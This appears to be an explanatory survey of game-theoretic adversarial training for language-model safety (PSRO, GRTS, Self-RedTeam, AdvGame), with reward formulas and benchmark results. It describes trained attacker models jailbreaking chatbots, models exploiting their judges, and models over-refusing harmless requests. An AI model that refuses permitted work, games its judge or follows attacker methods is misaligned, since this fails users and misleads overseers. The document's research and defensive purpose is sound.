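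A network can also keep its defenses against every past attack and still lose to a new one. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Earlier attackers had beaten KataGo by getting it to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing it. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Games from every earlier round stayed in KataGo's training data.

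The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of its games against the final KataGo, after training with less than 5% of the compute that had gone into that program. This attacker also used a ring, but with a different shape. The nine rounds had produced many versions of one attack, and KataGo had learned to beat those versions without learning to handle the next one.

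## Adding new attackers as best responses to the current mix

A store of past attackers contains whatever training happened to produce, and sampling them equally gives a weak old attacker as many episodes as a strong new one. The double-oracle method instead finds the mix of existing opponents that is hardest to beat, computes the best possible reply to that mix, and adds the reply to the collection.

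### The double-oracle method

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed the method for a robot that had to cross a building while an opponent placed sensors to spot it. The robot couldn't detect the sensors, so it needed a random mix of routes. Each side starts with one strategy, and the method then repeats these steps:

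1. Record how every strategy in the collection does against every opposing one.
2. Solve this table for a Nash equilibrium, which gives each side a mix of its own strategies.
3. Find each side's best response to the other side's mix, searching all possible strategies and not only those in the table.
4. Add the best responses to the table. Stop if neither side has anything new to add.

An oracle is any procedure that finds a best response, and the method is "double" because each side has one.

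The earlier example had two attack methods, A and B, and three defences. Suppose the base network starts out specialised against A and the attacker starts with A's method:

| Round | Defences in the table | Attacks in the table | Attack success at the table's equilibrium | Lowest rate the base network could reach by switching | Highest rate the attacker could reach by switching | Exploitability (percentage points) |
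|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Against A | A | 10% | 10% | 70% | 60 |
| 2 | Against A | A, B | 70% | 20% | 70% | 50 |
| 3 | Against A, against B | A, B | 40% | 27.5% | 40% | 12.5 |
| 4 | Against A, against B, broad | A, B | 28.9% | 28.9% | 28.9% | 0 |

In round 3, the base network uses its defence against A 40% of the time and its defence against B 60% of the time, while the attacker splits its attacks evenly. The best response to an even split is the broad defence, which lets through 27.5% of attacks. Adding it to the table lowers the equilibrium rate from 40% to 28.9%, and neither side can then gain by adding anything else.

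The last column adds up what the two sides could gain by switching. In general, if $\sigma_i$ is side $i$'s mix, $\sigma_{-i}$ the other side's mix and $u_i$ side $i$'s average payoff, exploitability is

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\sigma)=\sum_i\Big(\max_{\sigma_i'}\,u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\Big)$$

In a zero-sum game, this equals the gap between the two "by switching" columns. The true equilibrium rate always lies within that gap, so McMahan and colleagues stop once the gap is small enough.

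The method also provably reaches an equilibrium if each side has a finite number of strategies and the oracles find exact best responses. Every round either adds a strategy or ends the search, so at worst the table eventually contains the whole game. In experiments, the search ended much earlier. With 328 possible sensor placements, it took 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, compared with 104.2 seconds for solving the whole game directly.

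The method can still be very slow in the worst case. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes a game in which two players each pick a number. The larger number scores 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The right strategy is to pick the largest number allowed, but if the highest number in the table is 7, the best response is never more than 8, so the method climbs one step per round. With numbers of 20 binary digits, there are about a million options, and the climb from a random start takes hundreds of thousands of rounds on average.

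Attackers could improve in the same way if a small variation on the last attack always gets past the current defences. KataGo's nine rounds of training against variants of one ring-shaped attack looked rather like this. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds are often enough even in very large games.

### PSRO: best responses found by reinforcement learning

Nobody can search every possible language model for the best response to a mix. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), that uses reinforcement learning instead. Each row or column of the table is a trained network. PSRO trains each new network against opponents drawn from the current mix, keeping those opponents' weights fixed. It then plays the new network against every opponent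 in the table and records the average results.

PSRO also allows any rule for turning the table into a mix. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives ordinary back-and-forth training. Equal weights give fictitious play, an old method in which each side responds to the average of its opponent's past strategies. ARLAS samples its saved attackers in a similar way. An equilibrium mix gives the double-oracle method.

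The equilibrium mix can give some opponents no weight, so a new attacker may overfit to the others. In round 4 of the example, the base network never uses its specialised defence against A, so a new attacker would get no practice against that defence. To prevent this, Lanctot and colleagues reserve a minimum share of episodes for every opponent.

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" tested a faster, parallel version of policy-space response oracles (PSRO) on a game of laser tag. When two networks had trained only with each other, pairing them with networks from other runs cut their average reward by 34% to 72%, depending on the map. For networks trained with the parallel version, the drop was 6% to 15%.

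The results were less clear in a simplified form of poker with six cards. Both versions of PSRO reduced exploitability faster at first than a method based on fictitious play, but then levelled off at a higher exploitability than that method eventually reached. PSRO did better against a set of fixed opponents. The researchers suspect that PSRO is less precise because it picks one network for the whole game, while the other method learns how to randomise each decision.

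### GRTS: applying PSRO to conversations

Ma and colleagues built GRTS, the Gamified Red Teaming Solver, on PSRO. They describe a conversation as two nested games. In the token-level game, a network writes one message token by token to maximise the message's total reward. In the dialogue-level game, each move is a whole message, and the attacker and base network take turns for a fixed number of rounds. This game is zero-sum, and the attacker gains when a reply is harmful.

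Solving the dialogue game directly would require a search through the vocabulary at every step. GRTS avoids this by treating each trained model as a single move in a table, in the following steps:

1. Start with one attacker, which has learned to imitate attack conversations, and one base network, an ordinary chat model.
2. Train a new attacker with PPO against base networks drawn from the current mix. Each new attacker starts from the same imitation-trained model, not from the previous attacker.
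3. Train a new base network in the same way against attackers drawn from their mix.
4. Run conversations between all the new pairings, add the average scores to the table, and solve it for new mixes.
5. Repeat from step 2.

GRTS also pays a new attacker for being different from the others. If $\Pi$ is the set of existing attackers, the new attacker $\pi'$ maximises

$$U(\pi',\sigma_B)+\tau\,f\big(\Pi\cup\{\pi'\}\big),\qquad f(\Pi)=\sum_{i,j}D(\zeta_i,\zeta_j)$$

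Here $U$ is the attacker's average payoff against the mix of base networks $\sigma_B$, and $\tau$ is the weight on the diversity bonus. The vector $\zeta_i$ summarises the meaning of what attacker $i$ has written, and $D$ measures the distance between two such vectors. The bonus therefore compares whole attackers rather than individual attacks, as the curiosity rewards of the single-attacker methods do.

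The resulting attackers differed in what their attacks were about. The researchers used OpenAI's moderation tool to sort the attacks from five of them by subject. Across attackers, the share about hate ranged from 4% to 47%, and the share about violence ranged from 1% to 26%.

### What GRTS achieved

All the models in the experiment had 3 billion parameters. Each conversation had three rounds. The first message came from a dataset of human-written prompts, so the attacker wrote only the second and third. A toxicity model trained on human judgments of safety scored each reply, and any score above zero counted as a violation.

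Over 15 iterations, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8, in units of the toxicity score. The share of first-round replies that were violations fell from 52% to 1%, but the prompts in that round were human-written and also in the training data, so this result doesn't show how the base network handles new ones. In the later rounds, where the trained attackers write the messages, the final violation rate was about 10%. Both sides had improved by then. The untrained attacker succeeded 40% of the time against the untrained base network but almost never against the trained ones, while the last attacker succeeded 70% of the time against the untrained base network.

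Because both networks see the conversation so far, a harmful reply in one round makes another more likely in the next, and a refusal makes further refusals more likely. With the total number of rounds held constant, training on conversations of three to five rounds gave a better balance of helpfulness and safety than training on conversations of one or two.

Ma and colleagues compared GRTS with training one side against a single fixed opponent. In the table below, a positive score means that the replies were harmful on average:

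| Attacker | Base network | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against that attacker | −9.65 |
| From GRTS | Trained against the fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against a fixed base network | That base network | +10.02 |
| Trained against a fixed base network | From GRTS | −6.90 |

A network trained against one fixed opponent beat that opponent easily but lost badly to a network from GRTS. This is good evidence that training against one fixed opponent leads to overfitting. It is weaker evidence for keeping a mix of opponents, because GRTS also differs from the baseline in training both sides. A fairer comparison would train each new network against only the latest opponent, as the ARLAS researchers did in their variant without a population.

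The GRTS attackers also worked on larger models they had never trained against. These are the shares of third-round replies that the toxicity model marked as violations:

| Base network | Attacker trained by imitation only | Attacker trained against one opponent | GRTS attacker, iteration 5 | GRTS attacker, iteration 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 (7B) | 28% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 16% | 10% | 9% | 28% |
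| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 9% | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1% | 4% | 1% | 11% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 0% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

The attacker from iteration 12 was the strongest in every case, while the one from iteration 5 was often no better than an attacker trained against a single opponent. Every new attacker starts from the same model, so the later one was probably stronger because it trained against base networks that were harder to attack.

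The toxicity model that scored this test had also rewarded the attackers in training, and it made some strange errors. One attacker asked three chatbots for a news headline about Donald Trump. They wrote ordinary headlines, but the toxicity model gave them scores of 15, 7 and 12. Perspective API, a widely used detector of harmful text, flagged none of them. So some of the successes counted in the 56% may be harmless replies from the base network that the toxicity model scored as toxic by mistake.

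The judge's quality affected training too. A toxicity model trained on 30,000 examples instead of 300,000 overfitted and produced much larger rewards. With this judge, GRTS became far less stable and its mode collapse got much worse.

### How far the convergence guarantee reaches

Ma and colleagues prove that GRTS converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if it updates each side's strategy by a rule of roughly this form:

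$$\pi^{t+1}=(1-\alpha_{t+1})\,\pi^{t}+\alpha_{t+1}\big(\mathrm{BR}^{\tau_t}(\pi_{-}^{t})+Y_{t+1}\big)$$

Each new strategy is the old one moved a small step $\alpha$ towards the best response $\mathrm{BR}$ to the opponent's current strategy $\pi_-^t$. $Y$ is random error in the update. The proof assumes that the diversity measure $f$ is concave, that its weight $\tau_t$ shrinks to zero, that the steps shrink fast enough, and that the random errors average out. Under these conditions, GRTS behaves like a generalised form of fictitious play, which other researchers had already shown to converge in zero-sum games.

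The experiment doesn't meet these conditions. The rule above is a running average, while the algorithm solves the table again in each iteration. The proof also applies as the number of iterations goes to infinity, and the experiment ran only 15.

The biggest problem is that the proof requires the best responses to become exact, but GRTS gets each one from a single PPO run of about 20,000 conversations. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, a 2026 paper that uses PSRO with language models for a different purpose, notes that computing exact best responses is rarely practical. If training had failed to find the broad defence in round 3 of the worked example, the method would have stopped with 40% of attacks succeeding, although a much better defence existed.

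GRTS takes the maximum in the exploitability formula only over mixes of models already in the two populations, so the score wouldn't have revealed the mistake. By this measure, exploitability is zero in every round of the worked example, even round 1, where the attacker could raise its success rate from 10% to 70%. The fall from 6.2 to 0.8 therefore shows that the existing models had less to gain against each other, but it isn't a limit on how well a new attacker could do.

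This is hard to avoid when there are too many possible attacks to list. *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (2025) reports that calculating the true gap was impractical in its largest games, so its experiments compare the trained policies by playing them against each other. Training a fresh attacker against the frozen defender, as the tests of adversarial herding and KataGo did, is more informative. Even then, the fresh attacker may not find the best attack, so the true exploitability could be higher than measured.

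The guarantee also applies to the whole mix of base networks, not to the last one trained alone. To rely on it, a developer would have to keep many networks and draw one at random for each conversation. In Lanctot and colleagues' laser tag experiments, using only the final network instead of the mix led to larger losses with unfamiliar partners on two of the three maps.

A language model that reads each attack before replying shouldn't need the mix of attackers. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains one attacker and one defender, therefore aims for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best reply to every possible prompt, not just those the attacker currently writes. Training may not reach this equilibrium.

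### The spinning-top hypothesis

A population is most useful in non-transitive games, where strategies can beat each other in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper. In a transitive game, anything that beats the current best strategy also beats every weaker one, so a single opponent is enough for steady progress.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggest that the games people enjoy lie between those where the more skilled strategy always wins and those where strategies only beat one another in cycles. If strategies are stacked by skill, with the width at each level showing how much cycling there is, the result looks like a spinning top. There are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, but many middling strategies that beat one another in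 cycles.

To measure the width, the researchers solve a game for its Nash equilibrium and put every strategy it uses into a first cluster. They remove those strategies, solve the remaining game, and repeat until no strategies are left. A large cluster means many styles are needed at that level. They applied this method to tables of about 1,000 game-playing programs per game and found the expected shape in real games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 records of human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the largest clusters in the middle of the skill range.

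The shape matters for training because, if a population contains an entire cluster, any strategy that beats every member provably belongs to a better cluster. In simulated learning, Czarnecki and colleagues found that small populations cycled among strategies, while those above a critical size, which varied by game, reached the best strategies in almost every experiment. Some games invented by theorists don't fit this pattern. No population was large enough to stop the cycling in the Disc game, and a population of one was enough in a purely transitive game.

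Ma and colleagues say that their red-teaming game is a spinning top too and that this confirms the need for a population. Their evidence is that the variance of the payoffs rose during training and then fell. But the variance could rise and fall this way in a game without cycles. Suppose attackers and base networks could all be ranked in a strict order of strength. The payoffs would be similar at first, would spread out when the population contained both weak and strong networks, and could become similar again once most of the base networks resisted most attacks.

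Their other results look fairly transitive. Later attackers generally succeeded more often, and later base networks generally resisted better. The comparison with single-opponent training doesn't show a cycle either, since the GRTS networks may just have been stronger. Cycles may not be visible in averages, so the hypothesis could still be true of red teaming. Clustering the payoff table would be a better test. Attackers and base networks play different roles, but Czarnecki and colleagues handle such games by having each player take both sides.

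### What the table costs, and who uses it

The table grows with the square of the number of networks per side. Starting from one model per side, 15 iterations produce 16 attackers and 16 base networks, or 256 pairings, and the next iteration adds another 33. Running 1,000 conversations per pairing would measure a 50% success rate with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The first 256 pairings would then take 256,000 conversations, compared with about 600,000 for training the 30 new networks. At these rates, filling the table would take more conversations than training once each side had about 40 networks.

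Training is also slow, because each new network has to relearn what earlier ones learned. In the large security games mentioned above, PSRO took about two weeks to train, compared with four days for the method the researchers proposed. The parallel version of PSRO is faster because it trains a fixed number of networks at the same time and adjusts the mix from sampled games, without storing a table. It is also less accurate, because each network trains against slightly outdated copies of the others.

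GRTS appears to be the only published system that applies the full PSRO loop to language-model safety. More recent methods are simpler. AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), trains two models against each other, and Liu and colleagues have a single model play both sides. *CoER* comes closest to the full loop because it stores opponents for both sides, but it doesn't solve for an equilibrium.

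PSRO is spreading faster in related fields. *PoolFlip* (2025) applies it to a simulated contest for control of a computer system, and describes the use of such methods in cybersecurity as still at an early stage. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each best response as a program, which is easier for people to read than a network's weights.

Language-model safety research lacks a direct comparison between an equilibrium mix and equal sampling, with the same attackers and amount of training. The poker results suggest that the equilibrium mix might help early on and matter less later, but those results may not carry over because poker depends on hidden cards.

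## Penalising violations without making the base network useless

A network that refuses every request never commits a violation. To avoid producing one, developers have to reward the base network both for doing its task and for resisting attacks. They disagree about whether the attacker's reward should be the exact opposite of the base network's.

### When refusing everything pays

The base network's reward can be written as its task score minus a penalty for violations and a penalty for drifting from the original network:

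$$R(x,y)=u(x,y)-\lambda\,v(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $u$ is the task score for reply $y$ to input $x$, and $v$ is 1 if the judge finds a violation and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a violation. The last term, averaged over replies, is the KL penalty.

Suppose half of the inputs are harmless and earn 0.9 when the network answers them. The other half are hostile, earn nothing, and cause a violation 30% of the time. Leaving out the KL penalty, a network that answers everything averages

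$$0.5\times 0.9-0.5\times 0.3\,\lambda=0.45-0.15\,\lambda$$

A network that refuses everything averages 0, which is better than answering once $\lambda$ exceeds 3. If all inputs are hostile, answering averages $-0.3\lambda$, so refusing everything is better at any positive $\lambda$.

The threshold also changes during training. If the attacker improves until 60% of hostile inputs cause violations, the threshold falls from 3 to 1.5, and a $\lambda$ of 2 that worked early in the run now favours refusing everything. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. If the original network would write a particular refusal once in a thousand tries, always writing it incurs a penalty of about $6.9\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$, the value Liu and colleagues use, this penalty raises the original threshold only from 3 to about 3.5.

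A selective network would do better than either of these. If it prevented nine in ten violations and wrongly refused one in ten harmless requests, it would average $0.405-0.015\lambda$, which is the highest of the three for any $\lambda$ between 1/3 and 27. But it has to learn to tell hostile requests from harmless ones that look similar, which is harder than learning to refuse everything.

An experiment in *MAGIC* shows a partial version of this failure. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on plainly worded harmful requests, without an attacker, then tested it on WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes harmful and harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. Attack success on the harmful prompts fell from 70% to 13%, but the share of harmless prompts the model answered fell from 99% to 50%. The model still answered almost every question in XSTest,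 a set of harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. It had apparently learned to refuse requests because they were phrased like jailbreaks.

### Making refusal cost something

The most direct remedy is to mix harmless requests into training. Liu and colleagues use equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and their attacker disguises half of each. The disguise makes harmless requests look suspicious too, so the base network can't treat elaborate wording as a reason to refuse.

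*CHASE* (2026), by contrast, excludes harmless prompts. It trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and relies on the frozen original weights to preserve helpfulness. This is risky because the adapter also affects replies to harmless requests, and no reward discourages it from refusing them.

Another remedy for prompt injection is to reward the base network for completing the legitimate task that an attacked input usually still contains. ARLAS counts a failed task as a loss for the base network, and Wallace and colleagues also reward finishing the task when they train with GPT-Red. Suppose every input in the example is hostile but carries a task worth 0.9, which the network completes unless the attack succeeds. Answering then averages $0.63-0.3\lambda$, so refusing everything scores higher only when $\lambda$ exceeds 2.1. This remedy doesn't work for most jailbreaks, because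 the network should refuse the request itself.

Developers can also keep different scores in separate channels. If a program adds several scores together before GRPO normalises them, the score that varies most dominates. For example, if one score is either 0 or 1 and another ranges from 0.80 to 0.84, the second hardly affects the total. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe AdvGRPO, a method from Microsoft that normalises each score $r_c$ within its group before adding them:

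$$\hat A=\mathrm{normalise}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\frac{r_c-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}\Big)$$

$\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that score, and $w_c$ is the score's weight. The base network's reward is a helpfulness score on harmless requests and 1 minus a harm score on hostile ones.

In three training runs of each version, replacing separate normalisation with a plain sum raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 30.4% and left refusals of harmless requests about the same. The difference is uncertain because results with the plain sum varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.9 percentage points. Any benefit from separate normalisation probably came through the attacker, which is scored separately on its success and the quality of its prompts. The base network gets only one score for any given request, so it has nothing to balance within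 a group.

Another option is to set a limit on violations instead of choosing $\lambda$ by hand:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[u]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[v]\le\varepsilon$$

Training then adjusts $\lambda$ automatically, much as DiveR-CT does to control its attacker's success rate, but this doesn't teach the network which requests to refuse. In the example, a network that couldn't distinguish hostile inputs from harmless ones would have to refuse about 97% of all inputs to cut violations from 30% to 1% of hostile inputs. Developers would therefore need a second limit, on refusals of harmless requests. Liu and colleagues describe some of their rewards as constraints, but they keep the reward weights fixed during training.

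Finally, developers can reward safe partial answers. If someone asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, for example, the network could explain in general terms how locks work and suggest calling a locksmith. AdvGame's judge gives such replies 8 to 10 points out of 10 and a plain refusal 3 to 5. *CHASE* gives every refusal a minimum reward and adds a bonus for giving good reasons and for redirecting the user to safe information. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), refusals and safe redirections get the same score, so training doesn't encourage the network to do more than refuse.

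Partial answers can also leak practical details. AdvGame's judge gives 6 or 7 points to a reply that reveals minor ones, more than it gives a plain refusal. If the network can't find a fully safe partial answer, it can earn more by leaking a little than by refusing.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and base network, with different instructions for each role. As the attacker, it receives a harmful or harmless request and writes a disguised version. As the base network, it sees only that version and replies. The model reasons before writing in each role, but neither role sees the other's reasoning, and the judge doesn't score it.

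The judge is WildGuard, a classifier that decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The base network gains $r_{\mathrm{harm}}$ for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains $r_{\mathrm{refusal}}$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the reverse. The attacker's reward is the negative of the total, so the attacker also gains $r_{\mathrm{refusal}}$ when it gets the base network to refuse a harmless prompt.

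Two more rewards fall outside this zero-sum part. One rewards following the output format, and the other rewards keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Without the second reward, the attacker could make every request harmful, and the base network would rarely lose by refusing.

Sharing one set of weights saves memory, but training for the two roles pushes the weights in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues found that normalising the advantages separately for each role was critical. Even so, safety training sometimes carried over into the attacker's role. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker refused to write roughly 25% of its attacks, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models.

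Self-RedTeam made all four standard models much safer without many more refusals. In this table, attack success is the share of disguised harmful prompts that drew a harmful reply:

| Base network | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 87.2% → 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
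| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 95.6% → 96.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |

After training, between a fifth and a half of the disguised harmful prompts still worked. In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), one of the method's developers, describes the procedure as 95% safer with 5% more refusals. The 95% comes from the best results, such as Llama's drop from 6.3% to 0.3% on plainly worded harmful requests. Averaged over the safety tests, the relative improvement was 33% to 45%, depending on the model.

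Liu and colleagues found that training the 14-billion-parameter model against a learning attacker with Self-RedTeam reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% when they trained it on fixed prompts. The model trained on fixed prompts answered slightly more of the harmless requests, at 98.8% compared with 96.9%. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed base network used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% in self-play.

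Both of those 14-billion-parameter models also trained on the original model's own answers to harmless requests. Without these examples, Self-RedTeam was safer, with attack success at 27.2%, but its general answers got worse. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, was 21%, compared with 38% with the examples and 37% for the original model. The game's reward depends only on harm and refusal, so it doesn't protect the quality of ordinary answers.

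Hidden reasoning mattered most for Llama. The trained model answered 53% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests without reasoning, 85% with it, and 94% once the extra examples were added. Attack success also rose in the same three settings, from 2% to 14% to 21%. Reasoning barely changed the share of harmless requests that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered.

### What the safety theorem requires

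Liu and colleagues prove that a base network at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every prompt. Their proof relies on the network being able to fall back on refusing every prompt. They assume that a refusal earns exactly zero because it is safe but unhelpful. The safety argument requires only that a refusal never scores below zero, but setting the score at zero also leaves room for good answers to score higher.

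Still, the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful network. Suppose that for one very harmful request, no reply scores better than a refusal. If the attacker always sends that request and the base network refuses everything, the two are in equilibrium, because the attacker would get zero from any other prompt too and the base network has no better reply to the one prompt it receives. In actual training, the attacker has to work from harmless requests half the time, so refusing everything lowers the base network's score.

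The rewards in training also differ from those in the theorem. Refusing a harmful prompt earns $r_{\mathrm{harm}}+r_{\mathrm{refusal}}$, the highest possible reward. Refusing a harmless prompt earns $r_{\mathrm{harm}}-r_{\mathrm{refusal}}$, which is zero only if the two values are equal. If $r_{\mathrm{refusal}}$ is larger, always refusing can score below zero, so the proof can no longer use it as a fallback.

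Liu and colleagues also restrict the game to base networks that answer harmless requests, and they say that the theorem applies unchanged. But this restriction rules out the network that always refuses, which the proof depends on. They could instead use a network that refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers all the others, but this is much harder to build than one that always refuses, and it is what the training is meant to produce.

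*MAGIC* proves a stronger result for the subgame-perfect equilibrium it aims for. If each prompt has a safe fallback that scores at least zero, every reply the network might give is safe, not just the average one. Because this equilibrium requires the best reply to every prompt, it also rules out refusing everything, provided the judge scores good answers above refusals. But the network doesn't train directly on prompts the attacker never sends.

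### AdvGame: rewards that don't sum to zero

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus and colleagues at Meta argue that the attacker and base network shouldn't have exactly opposite rewards. Their method, AdvGame, trains them as separate models. The base network should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by giving safe, related information instead of what the user asked for.

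Paulus and colleagues object to a zero-sum game mainly because it would reward the attacker for making the base network produce gibberish. A nonsensical reply neither complies nor deflects, so the base network does badly whatever the request was. In a zero-sum game, the attacker could therefore win by confusing the base network without ever getting it to do anything harmful. They say this makes the attacker's task too easy and the resulting base network less robust.

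AdvGame instead rewards the base network for deflecting harmful requests and complying with harmless ones, and rewards the attacker for getting it to do the reverse. Neither side gains from gibberish. The attacker writes two versions of a request, and if one changes the request's meaning, it automatically loses to the other.

The rewards come from comparisons. The attacker writes two versions of a request, and the base network writes two replies to each. The judge sees both replies to the same version and picks the better one. It then picks the attacker's better version by comparing the winning replies, so the attacker practises against the base network's better efforts. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, the base network's loss is

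$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. It measures the change in each reply's probability relative to the original model, so the KL penalty is built into the loss. The attacker's loss has the same form.

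When the judge scored each reply separately and the program then compared the scores, instead of the judge comparing replies side by side, attack success on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak and from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench. The score on ArenaHard, a test of answers to difficult user questions, fell from 61.3 to 56.3. During training, the version with separate scores had looked better according to its own judge, which suggests that the models had learned to exploit that judge.

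Paulus and colleagues also tested Self-RedTeam under the same conditions as AdvGame:

| Base network | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, HarmBench | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | ArenaHard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 69.6% | 31.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 16.8% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 52.2 |
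| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 8.5% | 4.7% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 58.6% | 25.0% | 98.8% | 84.4% | 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 14.9% | 72.8% | 75.6% | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 6.4% | 7.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% | 41.0 |

AdvGame made Qwen much safer while modestly increasing its refusals. Refusals rose much more for Llama, and the trained model failed to answer about 30% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weaker attacker that covered too few kinds of harmless but suspicious-looking requests. They suggest adding more of these requests from other sources.

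Non-zero-sum rewards don't prevent over-refusal by themselves. Llama trained with a version of AdvGame that used GRPO and separate scores had an attack success rate of 1.5% on WildJailbreak, but it answered only 45.6% of the harmless requests.

AdvGame has no safety theorem like Self-RedTeam's. Paulus and colleagues show that its game has a unique equilibrium, but in their analysis the base network is given the original request and whether it is harmful. The real base network receives only the attacker's version and has to infer both, which is the hard part of the problem.

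### How the two methods treat refusals and gibberish

The table below compares the rewards for different replies. For Self-RedTeam, it assumes that $r_{\mathrm{harm}}$ and $r_{\mathrm{refusal}}$ are both 1 and that WildGuard treats gibberish and partial answers as harmless replies that aren't refusals. AdvGame's rewards are relative, so the table gives only a rough ranking.

| Request and reply | Self-RedTeam, base network | Self-RedTeam, attacker | AdvGame, base network | AdvGame, attacker |
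|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refusal | +2 | −2 | Medium | Low |
| Harmful, safe partial answer | 0 | 0 | High | Low |
| Harmful, full answer | −2 | +2 | Low | High |
| Harmful, gibberish | 0 | 0 | Low | Low |
| Harmless, full answer | +2 | −2 | High | Low |
| Harmless, refusal | 0 | 0 | Low | High |
| Harmless, gibberish | +2 | −2 | Low | Low |

The objection about gibberish applies to a zero-sum version of AdvGame, where the judge looks for good deflection or compliance. It applies less well to Self-RedTeam, whose attacker gains less from gibberish than from a harmful answer and gets its lowest reward on a harmless request. The problem in Self-RedTeam is with the base network, which can earn as much for gibberish as for a useful answer. The KL penalty and the extra training on ordinary answers discourage gibberish, but the game's reward doesn't.

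The methods also differ in how they treat refusals. Self-RedTeam gives its highest reward for refusing a harmful request, so a network that offers safe information instead can earn less. AdvGame ranks the safe information above a refusal, although its judge can also rank an answer that leaks a little harmful information above a refusal.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* argues that the zero-sum form stabilises training and stops both sides from raising their rewards at once. That seems a weak argument against AdvGame in particular, because a reply can't both fully comply with a request and fully deflect it.

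### Which results can be compared

Results from different papers aren't directly comparable, because even the original models score differently. These are four measurements of Qwen2.5-7B before any adversarial training:

| Study | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 94.8% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 85.9% | 95.6% |
| *MAGIC* | 70.1% | 94.0% |
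| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 82.4% |

AdvGRPO, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame each changed compliance on XSTest by at most 1.2 percentage points relative to the original model. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that AdvGRPO preserves more compliance than the other two, citing 95.6% of requests answered, compared with 82.8% for Self-RedTeam and 81.2% for AdvGame. But they took the two lower figures from the AdvGame paper, where the original model answered only 82.4% of requests. In their own test, it answered 95.6%. The studies used different judges and settings, which can shift a score by more than many of the training methods do.

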